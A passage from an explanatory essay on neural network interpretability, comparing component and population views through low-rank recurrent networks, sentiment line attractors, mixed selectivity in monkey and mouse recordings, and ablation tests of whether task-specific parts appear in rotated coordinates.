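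If we draw new vectors m and n from the same distribution, every weight in the network changes, but the equation for k stays the same, apart from small sampling errors. The equation depends on the million weights only through a variance and an overlap. Claim 3 says that a computation can have a short description but no small set of parts. This network is a better example of that than the squaring layer in the first section, because the squaring layer depended on an orderly row of thresholds, while the wiring here is random except for one statistical relation.

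Real networks also have connections that fit no such pattern, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic added a large random component to the weights. This component weakens the organised activity and, if strong enough, makes the network chaotic. Below that strength, the reduction still works approximately. They simulated 3,500 neurons that received a steady input, which adds a second direction to the activity. Some neurons became more active, some became less active, and some did one and then the other, but the population's activity stayed close to the plane that the theory predicted.

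### What happens when neurons are missing

The equation also predicts the effects of damage. Deleting a random tenth of the neurons removes a tenth of the terms from the sum and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the overlap falls from 1.5 to 1.35. The network still stores the bit, but at a lower value of k. Deleting 40% reduces the overlap to 0.9, and the network loses the bit.

| Neurons deleted | Remaining overlap | Stable values of k |
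|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.84 and −0.84 |
| A random 10% | 1.35 | 0.68 and −0.68 |
| A random 40% | 0.9 | Only 0 |
| The 10% with the largest m, ignoring sign | 0.84 | Only 0 |

In a network of 1,000, a neuron contributes 0.0015 to the overlap on average, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would find none that was important. Yet the researcher could read the stored bit from almost any of them. A neuron with mᵢ = 1, for example, has an activity of 0.69 in one state and −0.69 in the other. The equation for k accounts for both results, even though the recordings would suggest that nearly every neuron stores the bit and the ablations would suggest that none does.

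The last row of the table shows that the neurons do not all contribute equally. A neuron's expected contribution grows with the square of its m, so the top tenth supplies about 44% of the overlap. Deleting those hundred neurons together destroys the memory, but on their own they have an overlap of only 0.66, which is also too little to hold a bit. They are necessary as a group but not sufficient, so somebody looking for a circuit would be wrong to conclude from the deletion alone that they are the memory circuit. They follow the same rule as the other 900 neurons.

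Herbert and Ostojic (2022) derived the corresponding result for connections in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. Removing a random fraction s of the connections multiplies the overlap by 1 − s. They also built a network of 2,000 neurons in which each neuron kept only 200 inputs, and it could still judge whether the average of a noisy signal exceeded a threshold. Removing more connections without adjusting the overlap preserved the type of computation but shifted the threshold, so the network began to respond to signals that were too weak.

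One neuron with a connection of 1.5 to itself would also hold a bit, so this task does not require a population. The example shows how a network with many neurons can do the task without any one neuron performing it.

Some memories seem to need large populations, at least when the wiring is random. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, designed networks from neurons with a time constant of about a millisecond. A thousand neurons could support a latent variable that changed about as quickly as the neurons did, but one that operated over seconds needed about a million. The rank-one equation may explain why. Below the threshold, k fades at a rate of 1 − σ, so for it to last a thousand times longer than a neuron's own activity, the overlap σ must be within 0.001 of 1. With random weights, the overlap typically misses its target by roughly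 1/√N, which is 0.03 for a thousand neurons and 0.001 for a million. Careful tuning could achieve the same precision with fewer neurons.

Dinc and colleagues make perhaps the strongest case for the population view. In animals, neurons can gradually change what they respond to while behaviour stays the same (representational drift). Dinc and colleagues propose that the stable units of computation are latent variables like k. They simulated networks in which almost every neuron changed its coding properties while the latent dynamics remained stable. The equation for the latent dynamics would have stayed accurate even after a catalogue of what each neuron does had gone out of date. The argument is weaker for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training.

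A defender of components can still reply that k is a feature, because it is the position along one direction in state space and has one meaning, the value of the stored bit. This seems right about the representation, so the network also fits claim 2, that parts appear after a change of coordinates. With several latent variables, one could even draw the connections between them as a small "latent circuit". But the bit persists because of an average over the whole population. The direction m only shows where the bit is and does not by itself explain why it persists.

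### Sentiment as a position on a line

Theorists either chose the weights of these networks or trained the networks on small artificial tasks. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studied whether training on real text produces anything similar, at a time when recurrent networks were still a common tool for processing language.

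In one study, researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network to decide whether a text was positive or negative. One was a plain recurrent network, and the others, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, had gates that control how much of the old state each step overwrites. The texts came from 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The activity of individual LSTM units, plotted over the course of a review, looked inscrutable.

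The activity of all the units together was much simpler. In an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions captured about 90% of the variance over 1,000 test reviews, whereas an untrained network's activity on the same reviews spread over many more. Sussillo and Barak's method located about 500 approximate fixed points in the trained network, which lay along a single curve. Such a curve is called a line attractor, meaning that activity away from it quickly returns to it, while activity on it barely changes. In a rank-one network, an overlap of almost exactly 1 produces a short stretch like this around k = 0.

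A review moves the network's state along the line. Words such as "delicious" push it towards one end and words such as "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. The network's output depends on the position along the line at the end of the review. To see how the pushing works, the researchers linearised the network around each fixed point and looked at the mode that faded most slowly. If a word's immediate effect on the units is the vector b, its lasting effect is approximately

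r · (ℓ · b),

where ℓ and r are two vectors belonging to that mode. The dot product ℓ · b reduces the word to one number, positive or negative according to its sentiment, and the state then moves by that amount in the direction r. The vectors play the same roles as n and m in the rank-one network. As the line-attractor account predicts, r pointed along the curve of fixed points, and the curve was aligned with the weights that produce the output.

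The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two of roughly 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of the first word's effect, and a mode with a time constant of 100 keeps about 17%. The effect decays even faster in the other modes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same arrangement in nearly all combinations of network and dataset, though the plain network also had another solution. So the same description applied to networks whose individual units had little in common.

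The linear approximation of the LSTM had an error of about 10% for a single step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. This failure seems to come from the approximation rather than the limits of linear models, because a linear model that the researchers trained directly was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM.

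A more serious gap is that the line attractor ignores word order. Moving along a line by an amount that depends on each word comes close to counting positive and negative words. A simple classifier that also ignores order scored 88.5% on the IMDB reviews, better than all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, while the best recurrent network scored 95.8%. The line attractor probably explains what the networks have in common with the simple classifier. The extra 2.4 points on Yelp must come from something else, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested that the networks might handle phrases such as "not bad".

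*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed this up with an artificial version of the task, in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. A GRU trained on it again had a line attractor, with a mode that barely decayed, but it also had short-lived modes associated with the two modifiers. An analysis that kept only the slowest mode could easily miss them.

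### When one random population is not enough

Researchers can test directly whether only the statistics of the connections matter. They train a low-rank network, measure the distribution of its connection weights, draw new weights from that distribution, and see whether the new network can do the task. If it can, the statistics are a sufficient description, and it doesn't matter which neuron connects to which. This resembles the test of the curve detectors in which researchers set the weights by hand, except that here nobody specifies any individual weight.

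Dubreuil and colleagues applied this resampling test in 2022 to networks trained on several tasks from neuroscience. For some tasks, one random population was enough. One such task is accumulating evidence towards a decision, which Herbert and Ostojic's sparse network performed with connections drawn from a single Gaussian distribution. But tasks that require different responses to the same input depending on context needed several subpopulations, each with its own statistics.

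The equation for k suggests a reason. Suppose a rank-one network receives two stimuli, A and B, and should respond to A in one context and to B in the other. In a single Gaussian population, the effect of each stimulus on k is its strength, times its overlap with n, times the average slope of tanh. A context signal can lower the average slope by pushing neurons into the flat part of the curve, since the slope of tanh is 1 at an input of zero but 0.07 at an input of 2. But the average slope is the same for A and B, so the signal scales both effects equally and cannot select one stimulus. The network can select one if one group of neurons carries A to k, another carries B, and the context signal pushes one group at a time into the flat part of the curve.

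Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, found such groups in a trained network and then looked for them in rats. The rats heard sounds that differed in pitch and location, and the context determined which mattered. A rank-one network learned a similar task. When the researchers sorted its neurons into groups by their connections and resampled each group separately, the network needed at least three groups to perform well. One group passed on the relevant stimulus in the first context, another did so in the second, and the third did not depend on context in this way. Recordings from the rats' auditory cortex contained a similar population structure.

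This partly supports the component view. The groups are parts with different functions, and silencing one should impair performance in one context more than in the other. But they are not parts in the Sherringtonian sense. Neurons in both groups responded to both stimuli, so a neuron's preferred stimulus would not have revealed its group. One can also redraw all the connections within a group without losing the function. An accurate description of such a network has to name a few groups and give the statistics of each.

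### Whether low dimensions only reflect simple tasks

All these examples are simple, and critics of the population view can argue that this is why its descriptions of them are short. A network that stores one bit needs one variable, so it is unsurprising that researchers found one. Sussillo and Barak acknowledged that they had chosen simple tasks on purpose and that the task influences how many dimensions the activity has.

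Later results give the objection some support. Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep running totals of several separate signals, with each total fading over time. With D signals, the activity stayed close to a D-dimensional surface, and each neuron carried some information about all the totals. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes a similar result for text classification, in which a recurrent network that sorts texts into N categories accumulates its evidence on a shape with N − 1 dimensions (a line for two categories, a triangle for three). If the number of latent variables simply follows the number of things a network has to track, low-dimensional activity reflects the task chosen for the experiment as much as the network itself.

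The sentiment networks only had to produce one judgement per review, so training could discard nearly everything else in the text. This is presumably why their activity collapsed onto a line, even though real reviews are complicated and the untrained networks had higher-dimensional activity. A network that has to predict the next word cannot discard as much, so the sentiment networks are not a counterexample.

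High-dimensional activity alone, however, is not a reason to reject the population view. In the rank-one network, the activity of neuron i is tanh(mᵢk). As k grows, the activity of neurons with a large m levels off sooner than that of neurons with a small m. The joint activity therefore follows a curve that bends through many dimensions, even though k alone determines the position on it. Dinc and colleagues make this point in general terms. Noise can have a similar effect. In *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2025), Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens found that activity in linear rank-one networks stays within a plane if all the neurons receive the same fluctuating signal. If each neuron receives independent noise, the activity can spread over as many dimensions as there are neurons, with no change in the connections.

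The length of a population-level explanation therefore depends less on the number of dimensions in a network's activity than on how many latent variables its computation needs and how long their equations are. A memory of a few bits needs few variables, and their equations are short. A language model may have to track so many things that a list of its latent variables would be as long as the component view's catalogue of features, and each variable would also need an equation. The population view would then have the same problem of length as the component view, unless many of the variables obey one common rule.

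## What neurons that respond to many things at once show

Much of the motivation for the population view comes from recordings of single neurons. In many brain areas, a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called mixed selectivity. The neurons x₁ and x₂ in the first section had this property, but a rotation could undo the mixing because each neuron only added or subtracted two quantities. Neurons can also combine quantities in ways that can't be written as a sum, and a population of such neurons can support computations that a population of summing neurons can't.

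### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Let a and b each be 0 or 1. For example, a could say whether a tone is playing and b whether a light is on. Whatever a neuron does, its average response to the four combinations has the form

r = c + αa + βb + γab.

A neuron has pure selectivity if its response depends on only one of the two variables. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response depends on both but γ is zero, so the two effects add up. If γ is not zero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and the effect of the tone depends on whether the light is on.

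Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second in silence and darkness, 10 times with the tone and 12 times with the light. If the two effects were additive, it would fire 17 times with both. If it fires 30 times, γ is 30 − 10 − 12 + 5 = 13. Experimenters usually use an analysis of variance to test whether γ differs from zero by more than noise would explain.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure depends on which variables the experimenter chose. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if the experimenter treats written and spoken praise as two variables, and pure if the experimenter treats praise as one.

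### Why exclusive-or needs a nonlinear neuron

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the rule "one or the other, but not both". Suppose a downstream neuron should fire exactly when a XOR b is true, and that it is a linear readout, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.

| a | b | Should the readout fire? | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
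| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

If the inputs carry only a and b, with weights u and v, the totals for the four rows are 0, v, u and u + v. The two totals that should exceed the threshold add up to u + v, and so do the two that should not. But two numbers above a threshold add up to more than two numbers at or below it, so no choice of weights and threshold works. Extra neurons that carry a + b, a − b or any other weighted sum of a and b don't help, because they only change u and v.

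One neuron that carries the product ab solves the problem. With weights of 1 on a, 1 on b and −2 on ab, the readout gets the totals in the last column, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer every time. A single ReLU can compute the product. If it receives a + b − 1, it outputs 1 when both variables are 1, and 0 otherwise.

In state space, the neurons for a and b place the four combinations at the corners of a square. XOR requires a linear readout to separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other, which no straight line can do. The product neuron adds a third axis and lifts the corner (1, 1) out of the plane. The four points now form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate them into any two groups. The mixing has to be nonlinear to raise the dimensionality, because linear mixing only tilts the square and leaves the four points in a plane.

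The tetrahedron lets a downstream neuron learn more rules than the square does. There are 16 ways to assign "fire" or "don't fire" to the four combinations. A linear readout can learn 14 of them from the square, all except XOR and its opposite, and all 16 from the tetrahedron. The gap widens quickly with more variables. If the population carries only the separate variables, a linear readout can learn 104 of the 256 possible rules for three variables and 1,882 of the 65,536 for four. If the population also carries all the products of those variables, the readout can learn every rule by changing only its own weights.

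The nonlinear part of the response also has to differ between neurons. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, point out that if every neuron's response has the same nonlinear part, such as ab, adding neurons does not raise the dimensionality any further.

### What mixing costs, and what else it buys

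Twenty on-off variables have more than a million combinations, so a population would need more than a million neurons to separate them all in every possible way. Tye and colleagues calculate that the number falls steeply if the variables belong to separate tasks. Two tasks with ten variables each would need only about 2,000 neurons.

Mixing also makes it harder to generalise. Suppose a readout learns to output a from trials on which b is always 1. On those trials ab equals a, so the neurons carrying a and ab respond identically, and the readout may give each half the weight. When b changes to 0, the readout's total for a = 1 drops from 1 to 0.5, halfway to the total for a = 0. A readout that received only a and b would not have this problem.

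Neurons that respond to combinations of features can make a code more reliable. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compared noisy codes that use the same amount of activity and found that, in many cases, mixed codes made orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors. If separate neurons represent colour and shape, a red square activates two neurons, and changing it to a blue square turns one off and another on. If each coloured shape has its own neuron, the same change still turns one off and another on, but only one neuron is active at a time. The combined code therefore keeps these two stimuli equally far apart with half the activity. However, it needs 100 neurons instead of 20 to represent ten colours and ten shapes.

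A neuron that responds only to red squares has nonlinear mixed selectivity by the definition above, because its response includes a product term, but it is still easy to interpret. Johnston and colleagues add that rotating such a code leaves all the distances between stimuli unchanged, although afterwards nearly every neuron may respond to every stimulus. So the benefits depend on how the points are arranged in state space, not on whether individual neurons are easy to interpret.

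### Prefrontal neurons in a memory task

The best-known evidence that brains use nonlinear mixing comes from a 2013 *Nature* study by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues. Two monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then watched a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first (recognition). In other blocks, they saw three objects and had to look at the original two in the right order (recall). Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory, and found that many had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron, for example, responded mainly to objects A and D in second place, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

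To test whether the mixing carried information of its own, the researchers removed each neuron's classical selectivity, which is any difference in its average response. For task type, they added noise to every neuron's activity so that its average over all recall trials equalled its average over all recognition trials, but kept the differences between individual conditions. Although no neuron was now selective for the task by the usual standard, a linear readout of the whole population could still distinguish the two tasks. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial but rose as the monkey saw more objects. The same was true for the identity of each object when the researchers removed selectivity for that object instead.

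A readout with a threshold can identify the task even when every neuron, and therefore every weighted sum of neurons, has the same average in both tasks, because the readout does not depend only on averages. For example, if the weighted sum is 1 in all twelve recall conditions, −1 in eleven recognition conditions and 23 in the last one, its average is 1 in both tasks, but a threshold at zero identifies the task correctly in 23 of the 24 conditions. Before the monkey has seen any object, each task has only one condition, so a readout cannot distinguish the tasks if their averages are equal. This fits the rise in accuracy over the trial.

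Rigotti and colleagues then estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible yes-or-no classifications of the conditions a linear readout could perform. The dimensionality is the base-2 logarithm of that number. (The readout's adjustable threshold counts as one dimension, so 24 points can have 24 dimensions.) To simulate larger populations, they added artificial neurons made by relabelling the objects in real recordings. The dimensionality reached the maximum of 24, whereas with simulated neurons that had pure selectivity it stayed below 8. Neurons that each responded to a single condition would also have given 24, but most of the recorded neurons were active in too many conditions for this to explain the result.

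Dimensionality also predicted mistakes. The monkeys made enough errors for this analysis only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and the analysis used the 121 neurons with enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a readout could identify both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but it was no longer significant when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

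The monkeys may have failed because the nonlinear mixing had weakened, but the researchers only recorded the neurons and did not manipulate them. Something else, such as a lapse in attention, could have caused both the error and the drop in dimensionality. The researchers suggested that signals unrelated to the task might disturb the mixing.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (Kira, Safaai and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in mice doing a task that has the structure of XOR. The mice saw a black or white cue in a virtual maze and later had to turn towards the wall of the same colour, so the correct direction depended on the combination of the remembered colour and the arrangement of the walls. Neurons that mixed the remembered colour with what the mouse currently saw were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation.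 The activity of these neurons was more informative when the mice chose correctly than when they made errors.

Mixed neurons can also be abundant without training. *Reservoir computing* uses a recurrent network with random, fixed connections and trains only the readout. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016), 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons in such a network showed a significant interaction between two task variables. Random wiring followed by a nonlinear function is enough to produce mixed neurons. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that an animal or a network needs them, and their link with errors is more informative.

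### Recordings that point the other way

That link has not appeared everywhere. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from two monkeys that had to judge whether two squares, shown three seconds apart, appeared in the same place. A neuron counted as nonlinearly mixed if its preference for certain locations depended on whether the square came first or second. Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 posterior parietal neurons (4.4%) met this criterion. The test used a 5% significance level, so about 5% of neurons would pass even if none were mixed. The parietal result is therefore no higher than chance, and the prefrontal result is not far above it.

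The mixing also did not weaken when the monkeys made mistakes. The researchers measured it with the F statistic for the interaction, which averages about 1 when there is no interaction. In prefrontal neurons it was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. This is weak evidence against Rigotti and colleagues because, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge, the sample had little nonlinear mixing to begin with. It is better evidence that monkeys can do a demanding memory task without much of the mixing that the experimenters tested for. There was some sign that the mixing was useful, since the prefrontal average rose from 0.99 to 1.15 within a session as the monkeys got used to that day's locations.

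A different challenge comes from recordings of monkeys learning a new task. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys, starting with the first session. Each monkey saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond. A reward followed only a blue square or a green diamond, so the rule was XOR. The shapes could also be narrow or broad, which did not affect the reward.

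In the earliest sessions, the neurons' selectivities for colour, shape and their XOR combination looked like a random mixture, and a linear readout could extract all three. Over about five weeks, colour, shape and width became harder to read out, while the XOR remained equally readable. Average readout accuracy also fell across the 35 ways of dividing the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two groups of four. The share of variance between conditions explained by a single direction in state space rose from 47% to 58%.

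This is compatible with the 2013 result, because the neurons' responses became less diverse but remained nonlinear. A neuron that responds to blue squares and green diamonds alike combines colour and shape nonlinearly. But if every neuron did only that, the population would have one dimension, and each neuron would have pure selectivity for "reward is coming".

Such a signal might reflect only the monkey's expectation of juice. The researchers therefore added two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rule, and examined activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward. Early in learning, a neuron's preference between blue and green was not significantly correlated with its preference between the corresponding new colours (−0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37. The population had come to represent what a colour meant for the rule,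 regardless of which pair the colour belonged to.

Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference from earlier studies. Their monkeys faced one complete task from the start, with one feature that never mattered. Other laboratories often build up a task in stages or switch between tasks, so that information is irrelevant in one block and needed in the next. This explanation seems plausible, because the monkeys in the 2013 study had to switch between recognition and recall. If it is right, high dimensionality would be useful while an animal does not know which rule it will need, and wasteful once it does. But the two groups also used different tasks, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying only the training.

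### Variables the experimenter left out

Some neurons that appear mixed may respond to a single variable that nobody measured. Suppose a neuron's response equals a third variable, c, which is 1 on 80% of trials when a and b are equal and on 20% when they differ. An experimenter who knows only about a and b would find average responses of 0.8 when both are 0, 0.2 when either is 1 alone and 0.8 when both are 1. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the neuron appears to have strong nonlinear mixed selectivity although it responds to neither a nor b.

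Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, demonstrated the effect in a recurrent network that kept track of three objects while it moved through simulated rooms. The objects' positions were correlated because in half the rooms the three lay roughly in a line. Each neuron in the trained network encoded the position of only one object. But when the researchers analysed the network as if they knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to encode a mixture of those two. They suspect that the same thing has happened in some exploratory studies of navigation in animals, but they accept that many of the neurons in those studies really do encode a mixture of variables.

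The opposite mistake is also possible. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) warn that a neuron may look pure only because the task was too simple to reveal its other responses. Testing more variables can therefore change a neuron's classification in either direction.

Dorrell and colleagues also explain genuine mixing without relying on flexible readouts. They assume that a network's activity is as low as possible and cannot be negative. Take two variables that each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from going negative, which uses 1² = 1 unit of energy, so two specialised neurons use 2. If both variables can be −1 at once, a neuron that carries their sum needs a constant of 2 and uses 4, so specialising takes less energy. If their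 sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1 and uses 1, so mixing takes less. The result depends on whether the extreme values can occur together, even if they rarely do.

This may explain why two experiments on grid cells conflict. In one, rewards appeared in fixed places all day, and the cells' firing patterns shifted towards them, mixing reward with location. In the other, the animals also had periods with randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to encode only location. Neurons in networks that Dorrell and colleagues trained on similar tasks stayed specialised until every room had fixed rewards. So the same kind of network can have pure or mixed neurons depending on its training data.

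### How selectivity changes in larger models

In artificial networks, researchers can measure every neuron and repeat this in models of different sizes. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, did so for language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which recur in separately trained models. To compare two language models, they ran both on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart.

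The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly as that total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

The two populations also diverged in selectivity as models grew. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron's output weights favoured a small set of tokens. In the Pythia language models, this concentration increased with model size for Rosetta neurons but stayed near zero for the rest. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the twenty images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. The proportion of neurons judged to have such a feature rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

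One Rosetta neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the programming language JavaScript. The researchers used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of picks that were right with the share of JavaScript functions found. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in another model scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for picking at random.

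Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition for neurons. A feature that greatly improves prediction gets a neuron nearly to itself, and such neurons are similar in every model because the feature comes from the data. Less useful features share neurons in superposition, and each model arranges the sharing differently. If a feature's usefulness falls with its rank r as r^(−β), their calculation implies that the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Because the calculation assumes superposition, its fit to the data does not show that superposition makes the other neurons unselective.

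These results support the view that some neurons, and a growing number of them, are natural parts. But they also suggest that such neurons are a shrinking minority, which is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean. The measurements are indirect, though, since a neuron whose output favours no particular set of tokens could still have one clear job, such as preparing information for a later layer.

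### What mixing implies about parts

By itself, mixed selectivity supports only claim 1, that no neuron has a single job. Even that inference is uncertain, because the experimenter may have left out a variable, or the neuron may have the single job of detecting a combination, like the neuron for red squares.

It does not support claim 3, that no small set of parts carries the computation. In the XOR example, the neuron for ab is nonlinearly mixed, but it is also a component in the ordinary sense, because removing it makes the XOR readout fail while a and b remain readable from the other two neurons. A large population of varied neurons might have no such indispensable member, but we cannot establish that from recordings of what the neurons respond to. Mixing can also occur within distinct parts. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who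 imagined or attempted movements. Different groups of neurons represented different body parts, and within each group the neurons mixed the side of the body with whether the movement was imagined or attempted.

Disorderly responses are also not evidence for claim 4, that no description much shorter than the network exists. The responses of neurons in a reservoir network look as disorderly as any, but a short rule for drawing random connections describes how they arise.

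Claim 2, that parts appear after a linear change of coordinates, is harder to assess. Linear mixing fits the claim well, as in the example of x₁ and x₂. With nonlinear mixing, a sufficiently varied population also has separate directions for a, b and ab. But a population with the maximum dimensionality has a direction for every other classification too. The prefrontal recordings allowed 2²⁴ classifications, or nearly 17 million, and most were arbitrary groupings of conditions that the monkeys never needed. The fact that a variable can be read along some direction is therefore very weak evidence that the direction is part of the computation. Better evidence would come from removing the activity along that direction and seeing which abilities fail.

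## Whether the parts reappear in other coordinates

Rotating the axes separated a and b in the first section's two-neuron example. To test whether anything similar works in trained networks, Saha and colleagues removed candidate parts and measured which abilities failed.

They describe a layer's activity as a list h of D numbers, one per neuron, and convert it into new coordinates z = Qh, where Q is a matrix. They then divide the new coordinates into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. They look for separable blocks at three levels, which differ in what Q may do:

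1. Permutation: Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
2. Orthogonal: Q rotates the axes and preserves all lengths and angles. A block is then a subspace that can cut across every neuron.
3. Invertible linear: Q may also stretch and shear the space, as long as it has an inverse and its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, stays below a limit.

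Each level allows everything that the previous one does. The third is useful when the directions for two quantities are not perpendicular. Suppose a moves the activity of two neurons along (1, 0) and b moves it along (0.6, 0.8), so that

x₁ = a + 0.6b and x₂ = 0.8b.

A rotation can give the quantity a its own axis, but the perpendicular axis then carries 0.6a + b. The linear map a = x₁ − 0.75x₂, b = 1.25x₂ isolates both quantities and has a condition number of 2. If the two directions were only 8 degrees apart, the condition number would be about 14, and the map would greatly amplify noise in the difference between them.

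Part of the disagreement about whether such networks are modular is about what "modular" means. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, use "modularity" for groupings of neurons and "geometry" for properties that survive a rotation. In their terms, parts that appear only in other coordinates, and not as groups of neurons, would be geometry.

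### Scoring a double dissociation

To test a block, Saha and colleagues set its coordinates to zero at every time step, convert the result back into neuron activity and let the network continue. Let S₁ and S₂ be the losses of accuracy on each task when they remove that task's own block, and C₁ and C₂ the losses when they remove the other task's block. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂),

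or zero if this is negative. It is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, so a block that both tasks need scores badly.

They trained Q so that a linear readout of each block could perform that block's task. They then ablated each block on new trials to test whether the network itself relied on it.

The networks had 256 neurons and had learned 11 tasks from a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues. Some networks used tanh and others softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU whose output is always positive. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no shared requirement, Anti and DM1. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it reports the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one of these tasks as in the other, compared with only 30% in the tanh networks.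 Yang and colleagues had concluded from this kind of result that tanh networks lack this specialization.

| Candidate parts | DDI, tanh networks | DDI, softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, best grouping found | 0.08 | Between 0.59 and 0.73 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

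In the tanh networks, removing groups of neurons damaged both tasks, while removing rotated subspaces mainly damaged the intended task. At least for this pair of tasks, these networks therefore fit claim 2, that the parts appear after a linear change of coordinates.

The index cannot reach 1 here. The networks were over 95% accurate, and a response counted as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be correct 20% of the time. If ablation reduces a network to random responses, the highest possible index is about 0.75. Relative to that maximum, the softplus networks separate almost completely, and the tanh networks a little over halfway.

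### The context-dependent decision task

Two functions are harder to separate when they lead to the same kind of decision. In 2013, Mante and colleagues showed monkeys red or green dots that drifted left or right. A context cue told the monkey whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkey answered left or right in both cases (for example, right for red). The same dots could therefore require opposite answers in the two contexts.

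Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a version of this task. Neither a permutation nor a rotation separated motion from colour at any block size they tried. A linear map did, with an index of about 0.28, which comes from the accuracies after each ablation.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
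| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so reducing both tasks to guessing with no side effects would score only about 0.37. The separation is therefore better than it looks from an index of 0.28. But removing the residual lowers accuracy by about 15 points on each task, so the decisions also depend on something outside the two subspaces.

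Saha and colleagues also used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and did the same for colour. Each direction accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in its signal, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks evidently did not depend on them.

### A small circuit inside a large network

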